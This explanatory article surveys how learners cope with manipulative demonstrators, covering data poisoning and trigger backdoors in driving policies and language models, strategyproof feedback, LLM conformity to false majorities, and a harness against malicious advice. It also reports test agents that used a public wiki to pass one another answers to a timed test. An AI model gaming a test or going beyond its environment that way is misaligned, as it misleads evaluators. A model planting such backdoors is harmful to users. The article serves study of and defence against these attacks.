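where π(a) is the probability that a perfect demonstrator would take that action and A is the number of possible actions. Someone with an expertise of one acts perfectly, and someone with an expertise of zero acts at random. Expertise can vary between situations, so one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. ILEED searches for the policy and the expertise levels that make the recordings most probable.

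ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. In one simulated obstacle course, where only one of ten demonstrators was competent and the rest acted almost entirely at random, ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, while behaviour cloning scored 0.18. When Beliaev and colleagues sorted chess players into five groups by rating, ILEED's estimates of expertise put the groups in the correct order without using the ratings.

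The assumption that bad demonstrators act at random becomes dangerous when some of them are manipulators. Suppose ILEED considers only the choice of whether to check signatures, and each developer contributes many sessions. Honest developers check 80% of the time and manipulators never do. There are two ways to explain the data:

- If checking is right, honest developers have an expertise of 0.6. Manipulators fit this explanation badly, because even someone with no expertise should check half the time.
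- If skipping is right, manipulators are perfect demonstrators and honest developers are guessing.

Treating honest developers as skilled instead of random raises the average log-probability of their sessions by about 0.19. Doing the same for manipulators raises it by 0.69, because their behaviour is perfectly consistent. Treating manipulators as the skilled group therefore fits the data better once they supply more than about 22% of sessions (0.19/(0.19 + 0.69)). If they supply 25%, the check still appears in 60% of all sessions and a majority vote would get the right answer, but ILEED would conclude that developers should skip it. These figures are calculated from ILEED's formula, since the experiments did not include manipulators.

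Work on human feedback has the same gap. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four teachers with different specialities who compared pairs of an agent's attempts at a task. Asking the teacher with the most expertise on each comparison, instead of a random one, raised the agent's average score on a walking task from 259 to 890. However, the researchers told the algorithm how much expertise each teacher had, which nobody can observe directly in real people. At worst, a simulated teacher guessed, so none favoured the worse attempt on purpose.

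### How LEOS-IL works

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, dropped the assumption that bad behaviour is random. Their algorithm, LEOS-IL, assumes that there is one good policy and one bad one, and that every demonstrator mixes the two. A demonstrator's expertise, α, is the share of their recorded actions that come from the good policy. The bad policy can be as consistent as the good one, and the algorithm knows neither of them in advance. It works as follows:

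1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a model to predict which demonstrator produced each action. To do this, the model must give each action a score f, the estimated probability that it came from the good policy.
3. Count the share of each demonstrator's actions that score above one half, and use this as the new estimate of their expertise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If all the demonstrators end up with nearly the same expertise, start again with new random values.
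5. Ask an expert whether a few of the actions are good. If most of the model's labels for them are wrong, reverse all the scores and expertise levels.
6. Let the system practise the task, with higher rewards for higher-scoring actions. Meanwhile, keep retraining the scoring model to tell the best recorded actions from the system's own attempts.

Predicting who performed an action helps because people of different skill produce good actions at different rates. If one demonstrator has an expertise of 0.9 and another 0.1, and they contribute equally, 90% of the good actions come from the first. When everyone contributes equally, the model's predicted probability that demonstrator i produced an action is proportional to

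αᵢf + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − f).

If all demonstrators are equally skilled, this is the same for everyone, and knowing who performed an action reveals nothing about its quality.

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. Six artificial demonstrators each contributed 5,000 actions to every dataset. The good actions came from a fully trained policy and the bad ones from the same policy early in its training. In one test, expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, so half of the actions were good on average. In the other, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so only a tenth were good on average. The table shows the average scores. Its last column is for GAIL, an established imitation method, trained on only the good actions.

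| Task | Expertise | Behaviour cloning | Best of five rivals | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,342 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 2,318 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 21 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 308 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,754 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
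| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 28 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 437 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL outscored every rival that learned from the full data, and in the wider range it did about as well as GAIL did with only the good actions. Two of the rivals, behaviour cloning and ILEED, could not practise the task as LEOS-IL did, but three others could. These scores are averages from the end of training, which understates how well cloning can do on one task, Swimmer. In the wider range, cloning's best score on Swimmer during training was 329, slightly above LEOS-IL's average. On the other three tasks, cloning's best score was less than half of LEOS-IL's average.

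Demonstrators were easier to tell apart in the wider range, where the estimates of expertise were almost exact before the system began to practise. In the narrow range, LEOS-IL initially overestimated every demonstrator's expertise. On Ant, it estimated the worst demonstrator's expertise at about 0.15, when the true value was 0.05. Depending on the task, only 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled as good were good, but relabelling during practice raised this to between 88% and almost 100%. Without relabelling, the score on Ant fell from 5,932 to 3,316.

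When relabelling, LEOS-IL treats a fixed share of the recorded actions as good. Pan and colleagues set this share to its true value, which engineers would rarely know. On Ant in the narrow range, using 20% instead of the correct 10% cut the score to 1,757, whereas using 5% made little difference. Engineers who don't know how many demonstrators are manipulative would therefore do better to underestimate this share than to overestimate it.

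### Which group is the good one?

Step 5 is necessary because the recordings fit two opposite explanations equally well. Replacing f with 1 − f and every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ in the formula for predicting who performed an action swaps its two terms and leaves their sum unchanged. In the signature example, one explanation is that checking is good, honest developers have an expertise of 0.8 and manipulators have an expertise of 0. The other is that skipping is good, honest developers have an expertise of 0.2 and manipulators have an expertise of 1. Both explanations predict the same recordings, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right.

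Random mistakes are scattered, so an algorithm can recognise them without knowing which action is good. Coordinated manipulators are consistent, so if they always skip a check, the omission looks like a skill. An algorithm can try to tell manipulation from skill by assuming that most demonstrators are honest, but, like majority rule, it then fails when most are not. ILEED instead assumes that bad demonstrators are inconsistent, which favours the manipulators.

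LEOS-IL identifies the good group of demonstrators by asking a trustworthy expert. If a security engineer confirms that developers should check signatures, the algorithm can tell which group is good even when 90% of demonstrators are manipulators. Pan and colleagues used five questions in their main experiments, and a single question worked about as well on Ant. Even if each answer has only a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of five is right about 99% of the time. But a manipulator who can influence the expert no longer needs to recruit demonstrators to mislead the algorithm.

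One answer from an expert is enough only if good and bad behaviour each follow a single pattern, as they did in the experiments. Real data could contain careful honest developers, careless honest ones and careful manipulators. The algorithm might then mainly separate careful work from careless work. An expert would confirm that careful work is better, and the manipulators' skipped signature checks would be counted as good. To prevent this, the expert would have to be asked about signatures specifically. If the data contain ten independent choices, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label the groups, and the algorithm needs a trusted answer about each choice.

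### Looking for adversarial demonstrations

Some methods try to identify adversarial demonstrations directly. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving more weight to demonstrations that add little entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the demonstrated behaviour is. The weights must add up to M, the minimum number of demonstrations that engineers think they can trust. The algorithm then searches for a consistent set of that size.

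On a small grid where an agent had to reach the opposite corner, the algorithm gave no weight to one adversarial demonstration mixed with two correct ones. It could detect random demonstrations even when they outnumbered correct ones, because random behaviour is unpredictable however much of it there is. It had no such advantage against adversarial demonstrations, and in two simulated control tasks the learned behaviour became close to random once they outnumbered the correct ones.

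In the signature example, suppose 72 of 100 sessions show the check and 28 skip it. If M is 50, a perfectly consistent set can contain only sessions that show the check. If M is 20, a set of sessions that all skip it is just as consistent as a set that all show it, so entropy gives no reason to prefer either. Engineers must therefore set M above the number of bad sessions, which they usually don't know.

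A more recent method uses trusted examples instead. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, start with a small set of demonstrations that someone has verified. They train a classifier to distinguish this set from the rest of the data, which may be corrupted. If d is the classifier's estimated probability that a demonstration belongs to the verified set, its weight is

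d/(1 − d),

with a minimum of 0.001 and a maximum of 2. Demonstrations that resemble the verified ones count for more. Suppose every verified session shows the check and 72% of the other sessions do. If the classifier can tell the two acts apart, sessions with the check get a weight of about 1.4 (that is, 1/0.72) and the others get almost none.

On four simulated movement tasks, the method kept over 80% of its original performance when up to 60% of the demonstrations were corrupted. Ordinary behaviour cloning lost about 8 percentage points for every 10% of demonstrations corrupted. The guarantee that corruption won't bias the result is narrower than these figures suggest, because it requires the maximum weight to be at least 1/(1 − c), where c is the corrupted share. A maximum of 2 is therefore sufficient only when no more than half of the data is corrupted.

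The corruption was also easier to recognise than manipulation would be. Pandian and Baheri added random noise to actions or to the recorded situations, shuffled parts of the recordings, or reversed rewards, which behaviour cloning doesn't use. None of these resembles expert work with one deliberate exception. Their verified set was fairly generous too, at 20% of the expert demonstrations. A verified set would protect the coding assistant only if it included installations where the check mattered. If the engineers verified only sessions from a company whose server had already checked every package, skipping the check would look normal, and the method would give extra weight to the manipulators' sessions.

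## How much harm can a few malicious demonstrations do?

To win a majority vote, manipulators must supply about as many demonstrations as honest people do. They need far fewer if they only want the learner to do the wrong thing in one rare situation. Engineers call this kind of hidden fault a backdoor, and they call the cue that sets it off a trigger. The learner behaves normally until the trigger appears.

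### A racing program with a hidden fault

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) used behaviour cloning to train a model to drive in a simulated car race. The demonstrator was another program that already drove well. The researchers added a small mark to some of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, so that the model would associate the mark with accelerating. They altered 2.31% of the data in this way.

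Without the mark on screen, the model scored about 839 points, compared with 841 for a model trained on clean data. With the mark, it accelerated about 96% of the time. The damage depended on when the mark appeared. Showing it at 100 random moments lowered the average score from 833 to 795, while showing it at 100 moments when the model was confident that another action was right lowered the score to about −4,700. A less conspicuous mark did less harm, lowering the score from 858 to 577 when it was well timed.

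The numbers come from one simulated game, so they may not carry over to real vehicles. But every action in the altered data was still the one a good driver had taken, so an algorithm that estimates demonstrators' expertise from their actions would not have detected the alteration.

### How many documents does it take?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of planted documents, rather than a fixed share of its training data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). If it took a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because they train on so much text that even 0.1% of it is more than most manipulators could write. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion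 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

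A likely explanation is that honest text almost never contains the trigger. A behaviour clone learns how often demonstrators take each action in a given situation, and manipulators supply nearly all the demonstrations that contain the trigger. Adding honest text therefore leaves those frequencies almost unchanged. The trigger only has to appear often enough for the model to learn what follows it.

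In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour and that more harmful behaviours may be harder to plant. It also says that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models that later learned to operate a computer, and kept all later training clean. One trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request. When it appeared, models issued a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. They almost never did so without a trigger, and they scored as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

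However, 0.1% of the text amounted to about 500,000 documents. A second trigger worked less well, and reducing the number of documents to 2,500 lowered its success rate on the largest model from 20% to 1.4%. So 250 documents may be enough for gibberish but not for something more complicated.

### Does planted text survive?

Some people want to damage AI systems. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The project's organisers say that machine intelligence threatens humanity. It is unclear how many website owners will take part or whether companies can filter the code out.

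Most planted text never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to text posted in the comment sections of web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, so about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Getting 250 documents into the training data would mean trying about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

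They also measured how such comments would affect a model. The comments favoured one company, such as a carmaker, over a rival and made up 0.1% of the training text. A model with 1.3 billion parameters then preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction tuning of both models, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Clean training removed less of the effect in smaller models.

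The hidden commands in Hu and colleagues' models survived clean training much better. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Later training on clean preference data, which also concerned harmful requests, deactivated the backdoor. Clean training may work best when it covers the behaviour that the manipulator corrupted, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

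Clean data can make poisoning more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for users called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

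Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provided a contrast. With only the first set, the model could not determine whether German went with the name or with number lists in general. The second set showed that number lists alone did not call for German, so the name was the remaining cue. The same happened with harmful behaviour, although the effect was smaller. Engineers who screen contributors by training a test model on each person's sessions separately could therefore miss sessions that plant a backdoor only when mixed with everyone else's.

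### Good records and rare failures

Averages hide this kind of harm even when no trigger is involved. Suppose an honest developer chooses correctly 80% of the time in every kind of task. A manipulator always chooses correctly in 95% of tasks and always chooses wrongly in the other 5%, where someone may have tampered with a package. The manipulator has the better overall record, 95% to 80%.

Now suppose that a mistake costs $1 in an ordinary task and $1,000 in a risky one. Over 100 tasks, a coding assistant that copies the honest developer can expect mistakes to cost

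95 × 0.2 × $1 + 5 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $1,019,

while one that copies the manipulator can expect them to cost 5 × $1,000 = $5,000. The assistant would do best to copy the manipulator on ordinary tasks and the honest developer on risky ones, which would cost $1,000. To do that, it needs a separate record for each kind of task. Dividing records too finely brings its own difficulty, because 100 sessions spread over 50 kinds of task leave only two sessions of each kind.

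Random checks seldom help. If the dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 tasks, engineers need about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Planting that situation on purpose, like the tampered packages used earlier to test contributors, is much more efficient because the manipulator fails every such check.

But engineers can check only the situations they have thought of. If tasks differ in just 20 yes-or-no features, more than a million combinations are possible, and a manipulator needs to exploit only one. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an AI system is about to do, such as by requiring a person's approval for high-risk commands. An installer that rejects any package with an unchecked signature would stop the coding assistant's mistake even if nobody knew what triggered it.

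### Means, medians and the one-half limit

Robust statistics is the study of how to limit the influence of bad data. Suppose the coding assistant must learn how many days to wait before installing a security update. Five honest developers recommend 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 days. Manipulators who want users to stay exposed recommend 1,000.

| Number of manipulators | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 days | 2 days |
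| 1 | 169 days | 2.5 days |
| 4 | 446 days | 4 days |
| 5 | 501 days | 502 days |
| 6 | 547 days | 1,000 days |

A single manipulator can make the mean as large as they like by naming a large enough number. The median stays within the range of honest answers as long as manipulators make up less than half of the group, but they can still shift it. If a fifth of a large group are manipulators who recommend a very long wait, the median moves from the middle of the honest answers to a point above 62.5% of them. For yes-or-no questions, taking the median is the same as following the majority.

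No formula can overcome the one-half limit using the data alone. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, point out that if half the data are fake, the fake half can be an exact copy of the real half, shifted by a large amount. Nothing in the data then shows which half is real.

A median over the whole dataset gives no protection against a backdoor, because nearly all the examples that contain the trigger are bad.

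### When honest data are a minority

A learner can still narrow down the possibilities when malicious demonstrators outnumber honest ones. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of answers, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth.

Suppose 100 developers recommend a waiting time, and engineers are confident only that at least 20 are honest. Twenty recommend about two days, 30 recommend 90 days and 50 recommend 1,000 days. The median, halfway between 90 and 1,000, is useless. But if the honest developers roughly agree, the right answer must have at least about 20 supporters, and 100 people can form at most five separate groups of that size. Here there are three groups, so the possible answers are two days, 90 days and 1,000 days.

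Charikar and colleagues show that this idea also works for much more complicated problems, where each data point consists of many numbers. Bad data that resemble the honest data can move the answer only slightly, while bad data that differ a lot form a separate cluster. The guarantee becomes less accurate as the honest share, α, shrinks. For estimating an average, the possible error grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, so it is about five times as large when 4% of the data are honest as when all are.

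Choosing from the list requires some trusted data. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning and expect the number of trusted examples needed to grow only logarithmically with the number of candidates. If each trusted example eliminated half of the candidates, three would be enough to choose among eight. A security engineer could settle the waiting time by answering one question. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a similar approach can work for a simple classification task even when most members of a crowd are adversaries and the honest ones make mistakes.

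A learner can use trusted data to pick the best candidate, but this doesn't make the candidate more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so learners that relied on them also ended up with large errors. The paper investigates how to produce more accurate candidates.

### People who misreport their preferences

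Someone can also steer a model without hiding a backdoor or meaning harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people often say which of two answers they prefer, and anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour has a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one person cares only about brevity and another only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and zero on politeness. If both people are honest, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the system learns to give A. But if the first person claims to dislike politeness as strongly as the second likes it, A's total falls to 0.5 and the system learns to give B. The first person gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

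Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with one existing method, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating their view of a feature that nobody, including that person, cares about.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. The researchers also proved that, with k people, any such method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, however much data it has. With ten people, that is a tenth. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It states that when there are more than two options, a strategyproof voting rule must either always choose one particular person's favorite or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule can be terrible for everyone else, and the second fails when both options are bad.

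The solution is to assume more about the problem. When people disagree about a single number, taking the median of their answers removes the incentive to exaggerate. In the security update example, the developer who wants to wait four days could raise the mean to four by asking for 12, but the median would stay at two days whether that developer asked for four, 12 or 1,000.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this to many features. Their algorithm estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and then chooses the behaviour that does best under cautious assumptions about the errors in those estimates. It assumes that a person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the features and that the system can adjust each feature independently. The second assumption often fails for brevity and politeness, because polite phrases add length.

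Under these assumptions, what anyone can gain by lying is at most roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The shortfall from the best possible result is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term shrinks as more people take part, but the second grows unless each person also makes more comparisons. If the number of people doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The guarantee also depends on every participant being a separate person, so fake identities would undermine it.

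### What robustness costs honest minorities

The median resists manipulators because it doesn't reflect how extreme anyone's view is, so it also doesn't reflect how much is at stake for honest people with unusual needs. Suppose a model could describe every image in words. Of 100 users, 90 would find this a slight nuisance and lose one unit each. The other ten are blind and would gain 20 units each. The net benefit is 200 − 90 = 110 units, so the mean is positive, and a system that follows the mean would provide the descriptions. The median is −1, so a system that follows the median would not, even if the ten gained 1,000 units each.

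Limiting extreme values instead of ignoring them is a compromise. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse this as part of a theory of how poisoning lowers a model's general quality. Suppose a learner cuts every value above a limit τ down to τ. A low limit discards information from rare honest examples, while a high one gives manipulators more influence. If ε is the share of poisoned data, a simple version of the total error is

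1/τ + ετ,

where the first term comes from the lost honest information and the second from the manipulators. With 1% of the data poisoned, the best limit is 10 and the error is 0.2, half of it from each source. If only 0.01% is poisoned, the best limit is 100 and the error is 0.02. Reducing the poison a hundredfold therefore reduces the error only tenfold. The trade-off is less severe when honest people seldom hold extreme views, because a low limit then discards little.

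List-decodable learning can serve minorities better because it doesn't require one answer for everyone. Charikar and colleagues show that it can recover the groups in a mixed population by treating each in turn as the real data and the rest as fake. For the coding assistant, one group could be developers whose company has already verified every package and another could be people working on home computers, each with its own rule about signatures.

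The manipulators would form a group too. To keep an honest minority's rule and reject the manipulators', engineers need someone trustworthy who knows that minority's circumstances. They must also decide how small a group the algorithm should look for. If it looks only for groups of at least 10% of developers, it may miss an honest group of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 5% would include that group but also let in smaller groups of manipulators, allow up to 20 candidates instead of ten, and lower the accuracy guaranteed for each one.

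## Do language models judge well whom to follow?

Deployed language models already have to choose whom to follow when they read other models' answers, take advice from strangers, and argue with users who may be mistaken or lying. Researchers have tested how well they do this, and the results show whether engineers could rely on a model to judge sources for them. The tests don't show how a model weights demonstrations during training, because a message in a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters. A model could resist a lying user and still have learned a bad habit from thousands of recorded sessions.

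### Following a wrong majority

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted Asch's conformity experiment for 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions alone. Each question it got right was then repeated in a fresh conversation, along with the answers of seven scripted participants who all chose the same wrong option. Across nine tasks, the models switched to that option 13.3% of the time, compared with about 32% for Asch's participants. Asking the models to reason before answering cut the rate to 6.7%.

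Other tests have produced much higher rates. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four open models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. Three of these models each switched at most 16.9% of the time in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, but one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers in Qu and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation and asked it to answer again, which may suggest that the first answer was wrong. The questions and wording also differed, so a rate from one test doesn't reliably predict how often a model would switch in another.

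Wrong majorities did more harm than correct majorities did good. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the panel of peers was divided and 62.9% when it was unanimously wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the panel was divided and 51.5% when it was unanimously correct. Part of this gap may arise because the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that could help it answer them.

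It is also unclear how much of this conformity is a response to other people. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, inserted six lines such as "The answer is B" without saying who had written them. Six small models then abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to six numbered people lowered the rate to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. Repeating one line could be more persuasive than adding new speakers. Pasting the same sentence six times could therefore work as well on such a model as using fake accounts.

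*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports that once models had changed their answers, no filter could separate the harmful changes from the helpful ones, because doing so amounts to knowing which answer is right. It recommends avoiding a false consensus instead, since a unanimously wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one.

### Group labels and credentials

Soffer and colleagues then gave the models and participants group labels, some real, such as AI or human, and others arbitrary, such as Group Blue or Group Green. In some versions, one of the seven participants disagreed with the others and gave the correct answer. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer when they answered without reasoning first.

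| Group giving the wrong answer | No dissenter | Correct dissenter from the model's group | Correct dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models followed majorities from their own group more often than unlabelled majorities, and majorities from the other group less often. The drop was largest when the groups were arbitrary colours, with models following a majority of the other colour 4.2% of the time. Human majorities were an exception, since models followed them about as often as unlabelled ones.

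A dissenter did not protect the models from conformity as it protects people. In Asch's experiments, one person giving the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When the models were tested without group labels, one correct participant left average conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1%. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five smaller models conformed more. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to choose the wrong answer.

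Credentials had a larger effect than group labels. When Soffer and colleagues described the majority as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and didn't mention the model's own status, the models adopted the majority's wrong answer 19.6% of the time. When the model had the credential too, the rate was 23.5%, and adding a correct dissenter without the credential raised it to 35.8%. A manipulator could exploit this with one false sentence, since the models had no way to check a credential. Reasoning before answering removed most of the group effects, but the researchers did not test whether it also reduces the effect of credentials.

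### Going along to be accepted

People may follow a group because they think it is right or because they want it to accept them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these motives by giving models a question with no right answer. The model played one of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The researchers assigned it a preference for one fruit and stated in the prompt that a few voters preferred the other.

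Of the six models tested, four followed the others more often when their vote was public than when it was secret. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but reacted strongly to the review. To test whether models also conform in order to be accurate, the researchers told them that the others had seen the room's wall colour and lighting. Five models then followed the others more. In the one model whose internal activity the researchers examined, public voting and better-informed peers shifted that activity in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers, which suggests that different processes may be involved.

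The researchers could also direct this conformity towards a particular speaker. Four models were more likely to agree with someone whose proposals others had backed in earlier meetings, which is a second-order cue of prestige. In three models, some of this influence carried over to a stranger wearing the same colour shirt.

Going along with others on a choice of fruit is harmless, and the models may have been predicting how a person in that story would vote. But if a model also goes along with others when there is a right answer, its vote adds no evidence that the answer is correct. An engineer who wants independent judgements could tell each model that its answer is private and hide the other answers until it has committed to its own.

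### Copying on a public wiki

An accident in June 2026 provided evidence from outside the laboratory. AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their test environments, and they used it to pass one another questions and answers from a timed test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards.

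De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames. The agents behaved much like unbiased copiers. A page that took up a fifth of the last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing among recent pages. If two of the last ten usernames contained the word "Scout", so did about two in ten new ones. The agents also copied wording, mainly from the page they were editing. If ρ is the share of form A among the competing forms on that page, an agent wrote A with probability

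μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

μ_A is the chance of writing form A when the page shows only form B, and μ_B is the chance of writing B when the page shows only A. Their sum averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation.

The first writer has lasting influence when μ_A + μ_B is small. Suppose μ_A and μ_B are equal, so neither form has a natural advantage, and the first writer on a page uses A. Applying the formula repeatedly gives A an expected share of about 84% after 100 uses if the sum is 0.09, and about 65% if it is 0.28. A manipulator who arrives early could therefore set a convention for agents that come much later.

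De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the main patterns with simple models that included no preference for quality or prestige. But they studied page choice, names and wording, where matching others is useful in itself because agents that share a vocabulary can find and understand one another's notes. The agents might have been more careful about copying an answer they could check. The researchers also knew what each agent could read, but not what it did read.

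### Good judgement that models don't use

Advice usually comes with reasons, which may be false. *Under the Influence* tests six models on three kinds of task in which a bad choice could be expensive:

- finding a safe download of a video game while avoiding websites with viruses (four tasks),
- choosing the best of four online listings, one of which is a scam (ten tasks),
- choosing which of four proposed code changes fixes a security flaw (ten tasks).

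The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 played an adviser who knew the best choice and wrote a short argument for or against it. In one listing task, a classic car cost half as much as the others. The malicious adviser praised it as a bargain, while the helpful one warned that the price was suspiciously low.

Without advice, the models succeeded 71.2% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Being good at a task did not reliably protect a model from malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 75% to zero on the websites, but only from 70% to 60% on the code.

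When asked, the models could often tell the malicious adviser's proposals from the helpful one's. The researchers had them rate each recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). The ratings averaged −0.47 for the malicious adviser's recommendations and 0.54 for the helpful adviser's. The researchers conclude that the models fail because they trust the adviser and don't use this judgement when they act. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards models for agreeing with users, though the experiments did not test this.

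### How the vigilance harness works

A harness is a program that controls what a model sees and what happens to its output. The researchers built one that makes the model evaluate a proposal before acting on it. For each decision, the program works as follows:

1. Ask the model which action the adviser is recommending.
2. In a separate conversation that leaves out the advice, ask the model to rate the result of that action. Call this rating v.
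3. Treat (1 + v)/2 as the chance that a helpful adviser would propose such an action, and (1 − v)/2 as the chance that a malicious one would. Use Bayes' rule to calculate P, the probability that the adviser is helpful.
4. Move the current trust in the adviser, λ, part of the way towards P.
5. In a third conversation, again without the advice, ask the model what it would do.
6. Give the model's own choice a score of τ, an estimate of its success rate without advice, and give the adviser's choice a score of λ. Take the action with the higher score.

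The formula for step 4 is

new λ = λ + α|v|(P − λ),

where α is 0.5, so strong ratings change trust more than weak ones.

Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7. If the model rates a proposal at −0.6, P is 0.2 and trust falls to 0.41, so the program keeps the model's own choice. If the rating is 0.6, trust rises to 0.59, still below 0.7, so the program again keeps the model's own choice. On the first decision, the program accepts advice that conflicts with the model's own choice only if the rating is above about 0.89.

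This caution explains much of what happened in the tests. The table shows average success rates with the harness and with a simple warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative.

| Protection | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness gained 36.4 percentage points under malicious advice, twice as much as the warning did, but lost 17.2 points under helpful advice. It also used more output than the warning because it queries the model three times for each decision.

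A model that ignored all advice would succeed about 71% of the time in either case. By these averages, following advice without protection is best if less than about 32% of advisers are malicious, ignoring it is best above about 39%, and the harness is best only in between. These limits are rough because they rest on 24 tasks. The harness did better on the code, where helpful advice still raised success from 67% to 83%.

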